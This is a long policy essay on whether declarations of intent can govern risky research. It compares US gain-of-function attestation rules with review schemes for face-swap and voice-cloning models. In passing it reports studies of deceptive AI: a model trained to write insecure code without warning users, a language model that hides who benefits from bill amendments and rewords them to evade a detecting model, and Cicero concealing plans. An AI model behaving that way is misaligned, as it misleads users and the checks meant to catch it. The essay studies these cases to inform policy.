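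NIH later concluded that one experiment had produced virus growth that EcoHealth should have reported immediately. NIH learned of the growth from a late progress report, which it had not followed up on until nearly two years after the due date. EcoHealth disputes both that the report was late and that the experiment showed enhanced growth, and the auditors did not assess the science. They did find that EcoHealth could not obtain scientific documentation from Wuhan, where cooperation had ended after the Covid outbreak. The auditors did not accuse anyone of lying about the purpose of the research. Oversight was weak because it depended on a forecast at the start and on prompt reports afterward, some of them from an organization that NIH did not fund directly.

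University staff who run these reviews describe similar uncertainty. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop on the 2024 policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's goals but found its language ambiguous, and worried that institutions would interpret the same rules very differently. Some said they did not know how to apply the policy or explain it to their own scientists. The organizers had invited participants through professional networks, and the policy was not yet in force, so the workshop could not measure how often mistakes occur.

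Duke University concluded from its early experience with dual-use review in 2012 that investigators were "not fully ready" to identify such research themselves, according to slides posted by the university association COGR. But Duke thought biosafety committees could manage dual-use work even without an agreed definition.

Neither source measured how consistently researchers recognize their own work as covered. That would require giving the same protocols to many scientists and committees and comparing their answers. No federal agency publishes an error rate for this first judgment, so its accuracy is unknown, although US oversight has depended on it for two decades.

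### Signing under penalty

The 2026 policy turns that judgment into a signed statement, with penalties attached. Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator, who leads the project, must determine whether the research meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, or of the "potential" category that needs review, and attest to the answer in writing. A negative attestation states that the research meets neither definition. If the investigator thinks it may meet either definition, the investigator and a committee at the institution carry out an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members who know the science and have no conflict of interest.

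A designated official at the institution then certifies that each application is accurate and truthful, and the institution attests that the investigator has classified the work correctly. Next, the funding agency checks the attestations for proposals it might fund and looks for risky projects that the investigator and the institution missed.

A project in the "potential" category goes to the independent review body, with a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for keeping the work out of the banned category. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Its experts will come from fields such as microbiology, ethics and law enforcement, and it must provide their names. HHS kept the membership of the old panel confidential, and officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this research.

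The duty to declare continues after the award. Investigators must keep evaluating their work. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. The institution's committee checks at least once a year that a reviewed project is following its plan.

The review body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random, but it could audit none and still comply with the policy. The U.S. government has not specified in the policy whether auditors will only reread the application or also visit the laboratory and inspect its data. Rereading the application might not reveal an understated risk, because the scientist who understated it would have written that application. The number of audits needed to deter false statements depends on the size of the penalty and the auditors' chance of detecting a lie.

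A scientist or institution whose negative attestation is deliberately false can lose current federal funding and eligibility for new life sciences funding for up to five years. Failing to recognize and report an unexpected dangerous result can bring the same penalty, even if it was an honest mistake. Officials may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's, which gives a university a strong reason to check what its researchers sign.

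The policy also connects attestations to the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. Under the Act, a person who knowingly makes a material false statement to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not an innocent mistake. Recipients of funding must confirm that compliance with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This makes it harder for a defendant to argue that the government would have paid anyway, although courts do not treat the confirmation as decisive. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, so a laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false has a financial reason to sue.

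Investigators attest to what the experiment will or may do, not to their motives for doing it. Laboratory notebooks, orders for materials and the virus itself can all provide evidence that a statement about the experiment is false. It would be much harder to build a false-claims case by alleging that a scientist secretly cared more about a prestigious publication than about a vaccine.

### Progress by December 2026

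The policy, dated July 20, gave agencies until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees and name their responsible officials. NIH confirmed in a notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous remained paused.

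In December 2026 ASPR listed no reviews under the new policy, so there was no public record of whether the new attestations are more accurate than the old self-assessments. ASPR had decided that a federally funded research and development center, which works for the government under long-term contract, would run the review body, and it promised details later.

NIH has proposed another declaration. Under a draft biosafety policy open for comment until October 19 (NIH, 2026), an official at each institution would give a written assurance that the institution will comply. The assurance would be valid for four years once NIH approved it. It would cover the institution's general procedures, but NIH could not use it to check whether a scientist had classified a particular experiment correctly.

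### Researchers' objections and the government's reply

Some of the criticism comes from people who have long wanted stricter rules, including Lipsitch. He thinks the policy is so uncertain in practice that it could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told the same reporters that the policy would have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. The article also describes 40 projects that the government paused in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and others were antibody studies with no direct connection to making a pathogen more dangerous.

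The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the policy defines several categories of research too broadly and that stopping this research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asks what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

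The U.S. government replies that it does not intend to impede basic or applied research, and repeats the policy's assurance about medical products. It also says the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one.

The government has the better case on Doran's question. The old panel saw only what agencies chose to send, and the EcoHealth audit shows how little a funder may learn about work that it doesn't refer. The government's answer on vague wording is weaker. An assurance about what the drafters intended does not help an investigator who must sign a statement about an undefined "substantial risk". Vague terms also make the penalties work badly, because a cautious scientist may abandon harmless work for fear of losing five years of funding over a mistake, while a careless one can claim to have read the definition differently.

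Evidence on both the benefits and the risks of gain-of-function research is limited. GAO found no broad agreement on how far this research has led directly to vaccines and treatments. The literature it reviewed also identified no outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research, although one of the eight experts it interviewed was convinced that Covid had.

### What makes a declaration checkable

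Biology's system has gaps, but it gives reviewers some way to check what a scientist tells them. It relies on a named applicant, a written protocol, an employer and public funding. Developers of face-swap and voice-cloning models vary widely in how far they meet these conditions.

A named applicant has a reputation and a career to lose. A five-year ban on federal funding could end a virologist's research program, and the virologist cannot escape it by applying under another name. An established voice-cloning company is also identifiable, so regulators and customers can hold it to its statements. A hobbyist, however, can upload a model under a pseudonym and use a new email address to open another account if the repository closes the first. A rule that required a declaration without verifying identity would therefore put the most pressure on developers who already use their real names.

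Before starting work, the scientist commits in a written protocol to particular organisms, methods and expected results, which an auditor can later compare with what happened. A company could provide a similar document for a voice model, covering its training data, how much audio it needs to copy a voice, and what its filters block. Testers could check much of this, but their tests would measure the model's capability, not how strangers will use it. A hobbyist who has altered someone else's model may not know what its training data contained.

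Employers can check a declaration because they see the work. When the government gave universities a role in 2014, it argued that institutions are the most familiar with the research in their own facilities (Federal Register, 2014). A university also has a reason to check, since one scientist's lie could endanger its other grants, though it benefits from winning the grant in question. In a company, the employer usually makes the declaration itself and earns money if the model is released. Its lawyers or safety staff may still object, and an employee may report a false statement. Someone who builds a model alone at home has no employer to certify the work and no colleagues to dispute a false declaration.

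The government has power over the applicant through public money. It can refuse a grant, stop payments or sue to recover them, and the False Claims Act applies because the scientist asked for federal funds. The biology rules have less force over privately funded research. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the 2026 policy, and the U.S. government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research. For media models, a legislature could replace the threat of lost grants with fines or licenses, and a hosting site could make truthful declarations a condition of its contract. Both measures could work against a company with assets in the country but would have little force against an anonymous uploader abroad.

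Declarations are a weaker safeguard for open-weight releases than for biology because developers can't intervene after people download a model. A biologist makes the declaration before the work begins, and the funder can still intervene while it continues. If an experiment goes wrong, the 2026 policy requires the scientist to stop and report it within a day. NIH struggled to follow work at an institute under contract to its grantee even though it knew which institute was involved, whereas a developer may not know who has downloaded its model.

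A hosted service that sells to identified businesses is the closest parallel to the laboratory. The provider knows who the customer is and can ask for a written description of the project, compare it with the recordings and scripts the customer submits, and cut off access if they don't match. A studio that said it was dubbing a film would have trouble explaining hundreds of short phone messages in the voice of a bank manager. This check works because the provider can see what the customer is doing, and it would work nearly as well if the customer had never declared a purpose.

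## Published arguments for and against classifying by intent

The best argument for classifying face-swap and voice-cloning models by intent is that honest and deceptive users want the same capabilities. A rule restricting every model above a certain quality would burden dubbing studios more than fraudsters, because the studios would obey it.

*What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) suggests that regulation could focus on deceptive intent and actual harm instead of the technology, as the law already does with fraud, defamation and misrepresentation. The paper cites researchers who used deepfake methods to generate artificial heart traces that keep the diagnostic features of real ones while protecting patients' privacy. A broad rule against the technology could easily cover such work.

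Capability can also be hard to isolate. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on enforcing laws against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, points out that "nudification" relies on operations that are individually harmless and common in legitimate tools, such as selecting part of a picture and replacing it in a photo editor. Someone can also assemble an abusive system from benign components, so a regulator who wants to ban the capability has to decide which component has it.

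The comparison with fraud has a weakness. A fraud court judges someone who has already lied, and it usually has a message, a victim and a bank transfer to examine. Someone deciding whether to release a model has none of these, because nobody has used it yet. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law* describes a related difficulty with laws that define a generator of abusive images by the intent behind it. Prosecutors must show that someone intended the model for that use. Proof that it can produce such images isn't enough, because general-purpose models can too. According to the paper, how to apply these laws when there is little context is still an open question.

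Sometimes the context is plain from a model's title. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) sorted downloadable image models by title, without needing a declaration from the uploader. It counted a model as sexual if the title contained words such as "nsfw" or "porn", and as a deepfake model if the title pointed to an identifiable person, whose name the researchers looked up on Google. But an uploader who expected a regulator to use the same method would choose a less revealing title.

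### Purpose limitation, from data to models

A stated purpose can also create duties. Purpose limitation, a principle of EU data protection law, requires an organization to specify its purpose by the time it collects personal data, and restricts later uses incompatible with that purpose. Big data enthusiasts called the principle outdated because machine learning looks for patterns nobody anticipated. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes the decision to keep it as a political choice in favor of privacy.

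The declared purpose also affects how other rules apply. An organization may hold only the data it needs for that purpose, so a company that claims to clone only its contracted narrators would have trouble explaining a large collection of strangers' voices. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) found that data-driven systems could technically use much less data than they do, but also identified obstacles to compliance.

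In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose extending purpose limitation from data to trained models. In their main example, hospital researchers train a model to detect psychiatric disorders from the voices of patients who agreed to help improve treatment. An insurance company then obtains the model and runs it on recordings of applicants' phone calls. Data protection law does little to stop the hospital from passing on the model, because a trained model may contain no personal data. The proposed rule would restrict the training, use and transfer of a model to the purposes for which its training data was collected, and this limit would also apply to anyone who later used or republished the model.

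A developer would first state the model's purpose and check that the training data were collected for a compatible purpose. The developer would then assess what else people could do with the model, including unintended uses. If any of these were high-risk, the developer would have to register the model with a public authority and wait for permission before publishing it openly. The authority could instead require hosted access and hold the developer responsible for admitting only users whose applications fit the stated purpose.

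Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, a company that built a voice model for dubbing would have to state that purpose, show that the speakers in its training data had been recorded for something compatible, and list impersonation among the foreseeable misuses. Their triggers for registration do not name impersonation, but they include powerful open-source models. The authority might therefore tell the company to keep the model on its own servers, even though its stated purpose was honest and harmless. The stated purpose limits what people may do with a model, while its potential uses determine how the developer may release it.

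Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also distrust purposes that developers declare for themselves. Under the draft EU AI Act they analyzed, a system's risk category depended largely on the use its provider intended. They warn that providers could pretend to have a specific purpose to avoid the high-risk category. They would rather have a supervisory authority determine the purpose from the model's potential uses and the context of its development, and compare the documented purpose with how people actually use the model.

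Purpose limitation has a poor record even for data, where Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the existing principle "rather toothless". A new use need only be compatible with the original purpose, and the organization that wants the new use judges whether it is. Consent can make that judgment unnecessary, and anonymizing the data removes the limit altogether. In the abstract of their article's later published version, they write that with powerful AI models the principle is "often impossible to enforce". They see this as a reason to attach the limit to the model as well, though a skeptic could take it as a sign that the new limit would fail too.

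Purpose limitation would probably do more to stop a publisher from reusing a narrator's voice in advertisements than to stop anonymous impersonators. A court could enforce a legal duty to respect a model's purpose against an insurance company, which has an address, a regulator and business records. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice is already committing a crime and is unlikely to worry about also breaching the model's stated purpose.

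### The biology categories applied to generative AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, argue that powerful generative AI research should count as dual-use research of concern. They suggest a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm as one possible criterion, and do not think the mere possibility of misuse is enough. They note that people commit crimes with kitchen knives, but that it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They also locate the potential for misuse in the model itself, since a malicious user can succeed only because of its capabilities.

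Grinbaum and Adomaitis write a digital counterpart for each of the seven categories that the US biosecurity board drew up in 2007. Deepfakes appear under the first, which originally covered experiments that make a microbe or toxin more harmful. They acknowledge that software is not inherently harmful in the way a toxin is, and their version of the category instead covers what people can use software to do, including creating deepfakes, writing persuasive disinformation and improving cyberattacks.

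Grinbaum and Adomaitis's version of the biology category on disrupting immunity suits synthetic media better. Content generation has advanced faster than watermarks, fact-checking and other countermeasures, so people find it increasingly hard to tell genuine content from artificial. Their version has no equivalent of the biology category's exception for justified work, and they note that this harm is not necessarily intended.

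Other categories match less closely. The category on host range concerns victims in biology, but its digital version concerns attackers, because cheap models let a wider range of people carry out an attack. It is still useful to ask how many people could use a given face-swap model.

The mapping covers generative AI research as a whole, which is a bigger problem for release decisions. The biology categories are meant to pick out particular experiments for review, but a regulator can't use a label that applies to the entire field to decide which of two face-swap models to hold back. Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not want to prohibit the research, and they value the label partly for its symbolic and political effect. Several of their practical recommendations do not depend on the developer's stated purpose: testing models for both intentional abuse and unintended harm, publishing the results with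 the model, adding watermarks, and setting rules for how developers, users and others share responsibility.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede several limits, including that most AI developers can't be controlled through their funding and that any one country's rules have limited reach. The criteria were hard to apply even in biology. Under the guidelines, scientists were to consider scenarios that were "credible", "realistic" or "plausible", as well as ones that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen categories of damage. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think this language suited regulators and lawyers better than working biologists.

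They also acknowledge that reviewers will struggle to assess the benefits of a model designed for no specific purpose. The same difficulty arises with a face-swap model, because people can use its one obvious function for many purposes. Reviewers who know how a film studio benefits from using the model still know little about the benefit of letting everyone download it.

### The Deception Research Levels

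In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) reject classification by intent outright. They propose four Deception Research Levels for work on deceptive algorithms, partly because the EU's AI Act restricts deploying deceptive systems but exempts research on them.

An evaluator scores a project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: how many ethical principles its misuse could compromise, how severe the harm could be, whether it is reversible, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The highest score determines the project's level. For example, Starace and colleagues gave scores of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2 to a model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code without warning the user. This puts the model at level 3, although its average score is 2.

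Each level adds safeguards to those of the level below. Level 1 requires ordinary research ethics and documentation. At level 2, researchers must also keep the work in an isolated repository, log access and publish only a general description of how they built the system. At level 3, they must also develop ways to detect and mitigate the deception alongside the deceptive system, and obtain external review before publication. At level 4, they must also vet staff, notify a regulator, commission outside security audits and redact critical details.

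Starace and colleagues write, "Intent is unverifiable at scale." This claim is stronger than the argument they give for it. They accept that an ethics board can assess what a researcher says about a particular proposal. They object that the published method then circulates without the proposal, among people whom the original intent does not bind. Classifying by intent would require every later user to share the first researcher's motivation, and nobody could enforce that. They offer no experiment on how often reviewers can detect a false declaration.

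Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to create the inheritance that Starace and colleagues consider unenforceable. But for high-risk models, they would let an authority insist on hosted access, partly because it makes the purpose easier to enforce. They tacitly admit that a legal duty alone may not control someone with a downloaded copy, so the two positions are closer than they look.

Starace and colleagues test their principle on a language model that drafts amendments to real US congressional bills while hiding which company would benefit. When a second model identifies the company, the first revises its wording. The system's creators presented it as a study of how models can deceive without lying. Starace and colleagues do not dispute this, but they rate the work level 4 because anyone could use the published method as it stands. They rate a game character that two of them built to teach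 critical thinking by misleading players at level 2, and they do not lower the rating for its good purpose.

Starace and colleagues base their scheme on laboratory biosafety levels, which set the working practices, equipment and facilities for handling a microbe, chiefly so that it does not infect staff or escape. Dual-use review is about what other people could do with research results. Starace and colleagues credit the success of biosafety levels to classifying microbes by what they can do. But containment works because the microbe stays in the building, whereas a developer who publishes a face-swap model releases it deliberately. The publication controls that Starace and colleagues add at the higher levels are closer to dual-use review.

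The evidence for the framework is thin. Starace and colleagues applied it to eight published cases, all game-playing agents or language models. They included no cases involving images or voices, and they list vision among the areas they have not covered. One case was Cicero, an agent that Meta's researchers trained to play the negotiation game Diplomacy and to be largely honest. It still concealed hostile plans from other players. Starace and colleagues placed it at level 2 in hindsight, but they acknowledge that nobody applying the framework beforehand would have flagged it, because its creators neither sought nor expected deception.

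### An open face-swap model, step by step

A hypothetical developer wants to publish the parameters of a face-swap model that needs one photograph, works on live video, runs on a home computer and adds no watermark. The developer says the model is for film production.

Before scoring the model, an evaluator must decide whether it counts as deceptive at all. Starace and colleagues take their definition from earlier work by Ward and others. A system *S* deceives a target *T* about a proposition *φ* if:

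1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision or action;
2. *T* believes *φ*, and *φ* is false;
3. *S* does not believe that *φ* is true.

In one published account, a software system believes *φ* if it acts as though *φ* were true and would act differently if it observed that *φ* was false. In the same account, an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture.

Let *φ* be "the chief executive is really on this call". If a fraudster uses the model to impersonate the executive to a finance clerk, the clerk believes *φ*, which is false, so the second condition holds. If a comedian posts the same footage with a clear label, viewers don't believe *φ*, so the condition fails. The two cases involve the same model and output but differ in the user and the disclosure.

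The third condition fits a face-swap model badly. An evaluator could conclude that the model meets it trivially because it has no belief about *φ*. But Starace and colleagues also specify that a deceptive algorithm would behave differently if *φ* were true, and the model would not, because it combines a photograph and a video in the same way whoever is on the call.

Classification then depends mostly on the first condition, that the developer designed the model to make viewers believe something false. Realistic output isn't enough to establish this, so the evaluator has to look for signs of the developer's intent, such as a feature that disguises the output as an ordinary webcam. Deciding whether the framework applies therefore requires a judgment about purpose, which its designers meant to exclude. A developer who says the model is "for film" can argue that it falls outside the framework,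 however convincing its output.

The evaluator could treat the model and its user as a single system, but the answer would then vary by user and nobody could determine it before release. It would be better to ask whether an ordinary user could make a viewer believe something false with the model. This test would match what Starace and colleagues say they want, but it would also include photo editors and text generators, and the scoring would have to separate them. It would still miss sexual images that everyone knows are fake.

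Suppose the evaluator uses the repaired test and admits the model. The illustrative scores below are based on the framework's published criteria. Starace and colleagues have not scored a face-swap model.

| Dimension | Illustrative score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles compromised | 3 | Misuse can harm people, override their choices and hide who is responsible, but the model also has real benefits |
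| Severity | 3 | Fraud and sexual images can cause lasting harm |
| Reversibility | 3 | Victims may recover some money and remove some copies, with difficulty |
| Scale | 3 | Anyone can download the model, and abuse could spread across a platform |
| Vulnerability | 3 | Children are among the likely victims, though the developer did not target them |

The model would be classified at level 3 whether the developer declared a film purpose or declared nothing. The developer would need to build detection methods, arrange an external review and have a way to shut the system down. For a trained model, shutting down includes deleting the parameters from every authorized location, which is impossible once the public may download them. The level 2 rules on isolated repositories and access logs would also be hard to reconcile with public downloads. Starace and colleagues do not expressly forbid open-weight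 release at level 3, but a developer could hardly follow their safeguards and still release the weights.

A single score can also change the result. An evaluator who thinks that nobody can fully withdraw an intimate image would score reversibility at 4, which alone would raise the model to level 4. For borderline cases, Starace and colleagues suggest asking whether the system works on artificial or real-world material. A face-swap model works on photographs of real people, which favors the higher level. The top score for vulnerability requires "targeted exploitation" of vulnerable people, so an evaluator considering that score would again have to ask about someone's aims.

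Suppose the developer keeps the same model on its own servers and admits only studios whose actors have agreed. The score for scale might fall to 2. Severity measures the worst possible harm regardless of likelihood, so it could stay at 3 and keep the model at level 3. The difference is that a hosted service could meet that level's requirements.

None of this answers the original complaint about capability rules, which is that an honest studio and a fraudster who published identical models would face the same restrictions. Starace and colleagues defend the highest-score rule as deliberately conservative but leave open whether it classifies some projects too strictly.

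### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, offer an alternative to relying on either declared intent or raw capability. They assess how likely people are to use a particular system for a particular malicious purpose. For a voice-cloning model, that purpose might be phoning someone in a relative's voice to ask for money. The method can't assess a misuse that nobody has thought of.

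The assessment starts with plausibility, meaning whether *X* can do *Y* at all. Testers act as attackers and try to get *X* to do *Y* once. Success settles the question, but failure proves much less, because better instructions, extra tools or further training might bring out an ability the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. It matters particularly for open-weight models, which other people can keep training after release.

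Performance is how well a technology does a given task, including its quality, reliability, cost and ease of use. Researchers also need to compare it with the alternatives. In one exercise that Goldstein and Sastry describe, students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, but the study did not test whether the chatbot outperformed a search engine. Later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results. By the same reasoning, a voice model that only matches what fraudsters can already download adds little risk, while one that works from far less audio could add a lot, but a plain capability test would flag both.

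Researchers can sometimes measure performance in the field. In one experiment, they sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, who replied to AI-written letters only a few percent less often than to human-written ones. Researchers could not ethically phone unsuspecting pensioners in their grandchildren's voices, but they could work with a company that already plans to test its own staff, as Goldstein and Sastry suggest for phishing emails.

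The last stage is observed use, or whether people actually use *X* for *Y*. Investigators look at who uses the system, what they do with it and how often. Predictions can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to avoid detection. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) similarly argues that while some security researchers predict misuse of deepfakes from what the tools can do, social factors affect whether and how people use them.

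Intent still matters at this stage, but investigators infer it from users' conduct. A company that hosts a voice model can examine requests for signs of fraud, though doing so reduces its customers' privacy. For an open-weight model, investigators depend on journalism, public traces and databases of incidents. Many cases will stay hidden, and these may differ from the reported ones, so collecting more public reports does not necessarily correct the bias.

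Goldstein and Sastry set no threshold at which a developer should withhold a model. They also limit their method to general-purpose systems and exclude those designed for narrow harmful tasks. A face-swap model falls between the two, since it has one function and many uses. Deciding that a "nudifier" is designed for a harmful task is again a judgment about purpose, but that judgment matters less here than in the Deception Research Levels, because an evaluator could still apply all three questions to a nudifier and answer them quickly.

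Timing is a harder problem, because observed use is the most direct evidence of misuse, but for an open-weight model it comes too late to inform the release decision. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service, study how people use it, and then decide whether to publish the parameters. This study might underestimate misuse, because careful fraudsters would avoid a monitored service and wait for the download.

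## When a declaration carries information

People often have good reason to believe a statement they can't verify, so a declaration of intent can be informative even if, as Starace and colleagues object, nobody can verify intent at scale. For example, a pharmacist believes a customer who reports a penicillin allergy because the customer gains nothing by lying. Economists have studied when such statements are credible and what a listener can do when they aren't.

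### Statements that cost nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message "cheap talk" because sending it, whether it is true or false, doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff. The receiver can learn more from the message when the two parties want similar things.

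Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her ability, and an employer who does not. If Sally would enjoy a demanding job only if she were good at it, she has no reason to lie and the employer can take her word. But if the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor performance, Sally will want it whatever her ability and will claim to be able either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. With the payoffs Farrell and Rabin chose, the employer does best to offer her the easy job, so an able Sally misses out on the demanding one because a less able Sally would have made the same claim.

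Applicants for a voice-cloning model are in Sally's second situation. A film studio and a fraudster both want access, and both can write "film dubbing" on the form. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 applicants plan deception. Let *d* be the probability that a deceptive applicant declares a harmless purpose, and *h* the probability that an honest one does. The deceptive share of those who make the declaration is then

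0.05*d* / (0.05*d* + 0.95*h*)

If everyone makes the declaration, *d* and *h* both equal 1 and the share stays at 5%. A service that relies on a checkbox then admits all 1,000 applicants, including the 50 deceivers. The declaration is informative only if deceptive applicants are less likely to make it than honest ones.

This result does not depend on the figure of 50. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides from MIT, notes that messages are always uninformative in equilibrium if the sender wants a "yes" whatever the truth is. (In equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its behavior alone.)

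A person who always wants a "yes" can still be believable about something else. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which product it is, so the buyer can believe the seller's advice about which is better. That advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both gain.

A hosted service could similarly use declarations to decide what kind of access to give. An applicant who declares "dubbing" might get an account that can clone only the voices of actors under contract, while one who declares "speech aid" might get an account that can clone only the applicant's own voice. Honest applicants would then have a reason to declare their real purpose, because the wrong account would be useless to them. A fraudster would declare whichever purpose gave the account that was easier to abuse, so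 the protection would come from the limits on each account.

### Statements that cost a liar more

A reviewer can also ask for something that is harder for a dishonest applicant to provide than for an honest one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how education could reveal a worker's ability even if it taught nothing useful. This works only if able workers need less money, time or effort to get the education. If everyone needed the same amount, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from a diploma.

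In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker gets no education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and a more productive worker reaches the threshold if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any threshold between 1 and 2, so employers can then tell from each worker's education which group the worker belongs to.

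For a voice model, the equivalent of a diploma might be a signed agreement with each actor whose voice the studio will copy. An honest studio already has these agreements and can send them in an afternoon, whereas a fraudster must forge them and risk getting caught if someone phones an actor. But each applicant will weigh the cost of applying against the expected gain. A fraudster who expects to steal $200,000 will spend $5,000 on forged paperwork, while a community theater with an honest project may give up because it can't afford a lawyer.

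Raising the requirement doesn't always help, either. In Spence's example, a threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than a threshold of 1.1, but it costs the productive workers almost twice as much. A service that already deters fraudsters by asking for one document would only burden honest customers by asking for five.

Identity checks are cheap. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) cites a commercial service whose prices started at $2 per check. The fee can't separate honest applicants from dishonest ones, because both can easily pay it. Giving a real name is riskier for a fraudster than for an honest applicant, because the police or a victim's lawyer can use it later. A fraudster who can buy a stolen identity avoids that risk.

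Employers in Spence's model also see how productive people are after hiring them, and correct their beliefs about what a diploma means. A hosted service can do the same by comparing its customers' paperwork with their later conduct.

### Paying for checks

If the applicant's statement is not believable by itself, the reviewer can pay to verify it. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a firm that knows how well its project has done and an investor who can find out only through a costly audit. Under the best contract with a fixed audit rule, the firm owes a set amount, and the investor audits it only if it reports that it can't pay. The investor doesn't need to check a firm that pays in full, because the firm gains nothing by exaggerating its success. Townsend also showed that auditing at random can work better than a fixed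 rule.

By the same logic, a service that exempts harmless purposes from its restrictions needs to check only the applicants who claim the exemption, because nobody would lie to get the restricted version. But if the restricted version is poor, almost everyone will claim the exemption and the service will have to check them all. A good restricted version, with a consent check and a watermark, would satisfy many honest customers and leave more time to examine the rest.

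Reviewers may not have enough time to check every declaration. *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (2026) models a reviewer who has more places to give out than checks to use. Once the checks run out, the reviewer can do no better than give the remaining places to whoever arrives, regardless of what they report. The model assumes that no recipient does harm. A reviewer worried about fraud might refuse everyone instead, but the applicants' statements would still make no difference.

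Townsend assumed that an audit always reveals the truth, which is too optimistic for a check on 1,000 strangers. Suppose the check stops 80% of deceptive applicants and wrongly stops 10% of honest ones.

| | Checkbox | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive applicants admitted | 50 | 10 |
| Honest applicants admitted | 950 | 855 |
| Honest applicants refused | 0 | 95 |
| Deceptive share of those admitted | 5% | About 1.2% |

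The check rejects four-fifths of the deceptive applicants, but 95 of the 135 people it rejects are honest. Honest applicants outnumber deceptive ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrongful rejections. If only 10 of the 1,000 applicants were deceptive, 99 of the 107 people rejected would be honest.

The service refuses about 2.4 honest applicants for each deceiver it stops. That may be acceptable if the deceiver would have emptied several pensioners' bank accounts and the honest applicants are studios that can appeal within a week. It is much harder to justify if one of those refused is a patient with ALS who has only a few weeks left to record her voice.

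Deceivers can also try again. If they can open a new account after each refusal, and each attempt has the same 20% chance of success, about 24 of the 50 will have got through after three attempts. A service needs to recognize returning applicants, or its check will become less useful with every attempt.

### Making false statements too expensive

Penalties can discourage people from lying even if reviewers check only some of them. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offense if its expected benefit exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. For a person who is indifferent to risk and has no better alternative, a false statement stops being worthwhile when

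audit rate × chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose the chance of detection, meaning the probability that an audit exposes the lie, is 50%, and the audit rate is 25%, the most that the 2026 US biology policy allows for negative attestations. A liar then has a 12.5% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed eight times the gain (or seven times if the liar also has to give back the gain). If reviewers audited only 5% of statements, the penalty would have to exceed 40 times the gain.

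The same audit rate and chance of detection have very different effects on a funded laboratory, an identified business and an anonymous user. The dollar amounts are again illustrative.

| Who makes the false statement | Gain | Penalty if caught | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded laboratory | $1,000,000 | $13,000,000 | $1,625,000 |
| Identified business customer | $20,000 | $200,000 | $25,000 |
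| Anonymous user | $2,000 | $10 | $1.25 |

The laboratory would gain a $1 million grant by lying. If caught, it would lose $10 million in other grants over five years and pay $3 million in damages. The expected loss exceeds the gain, and would continue to unless the audit rate fell below about 15%. The policy requires no audits, so the real rate could easily be lower.

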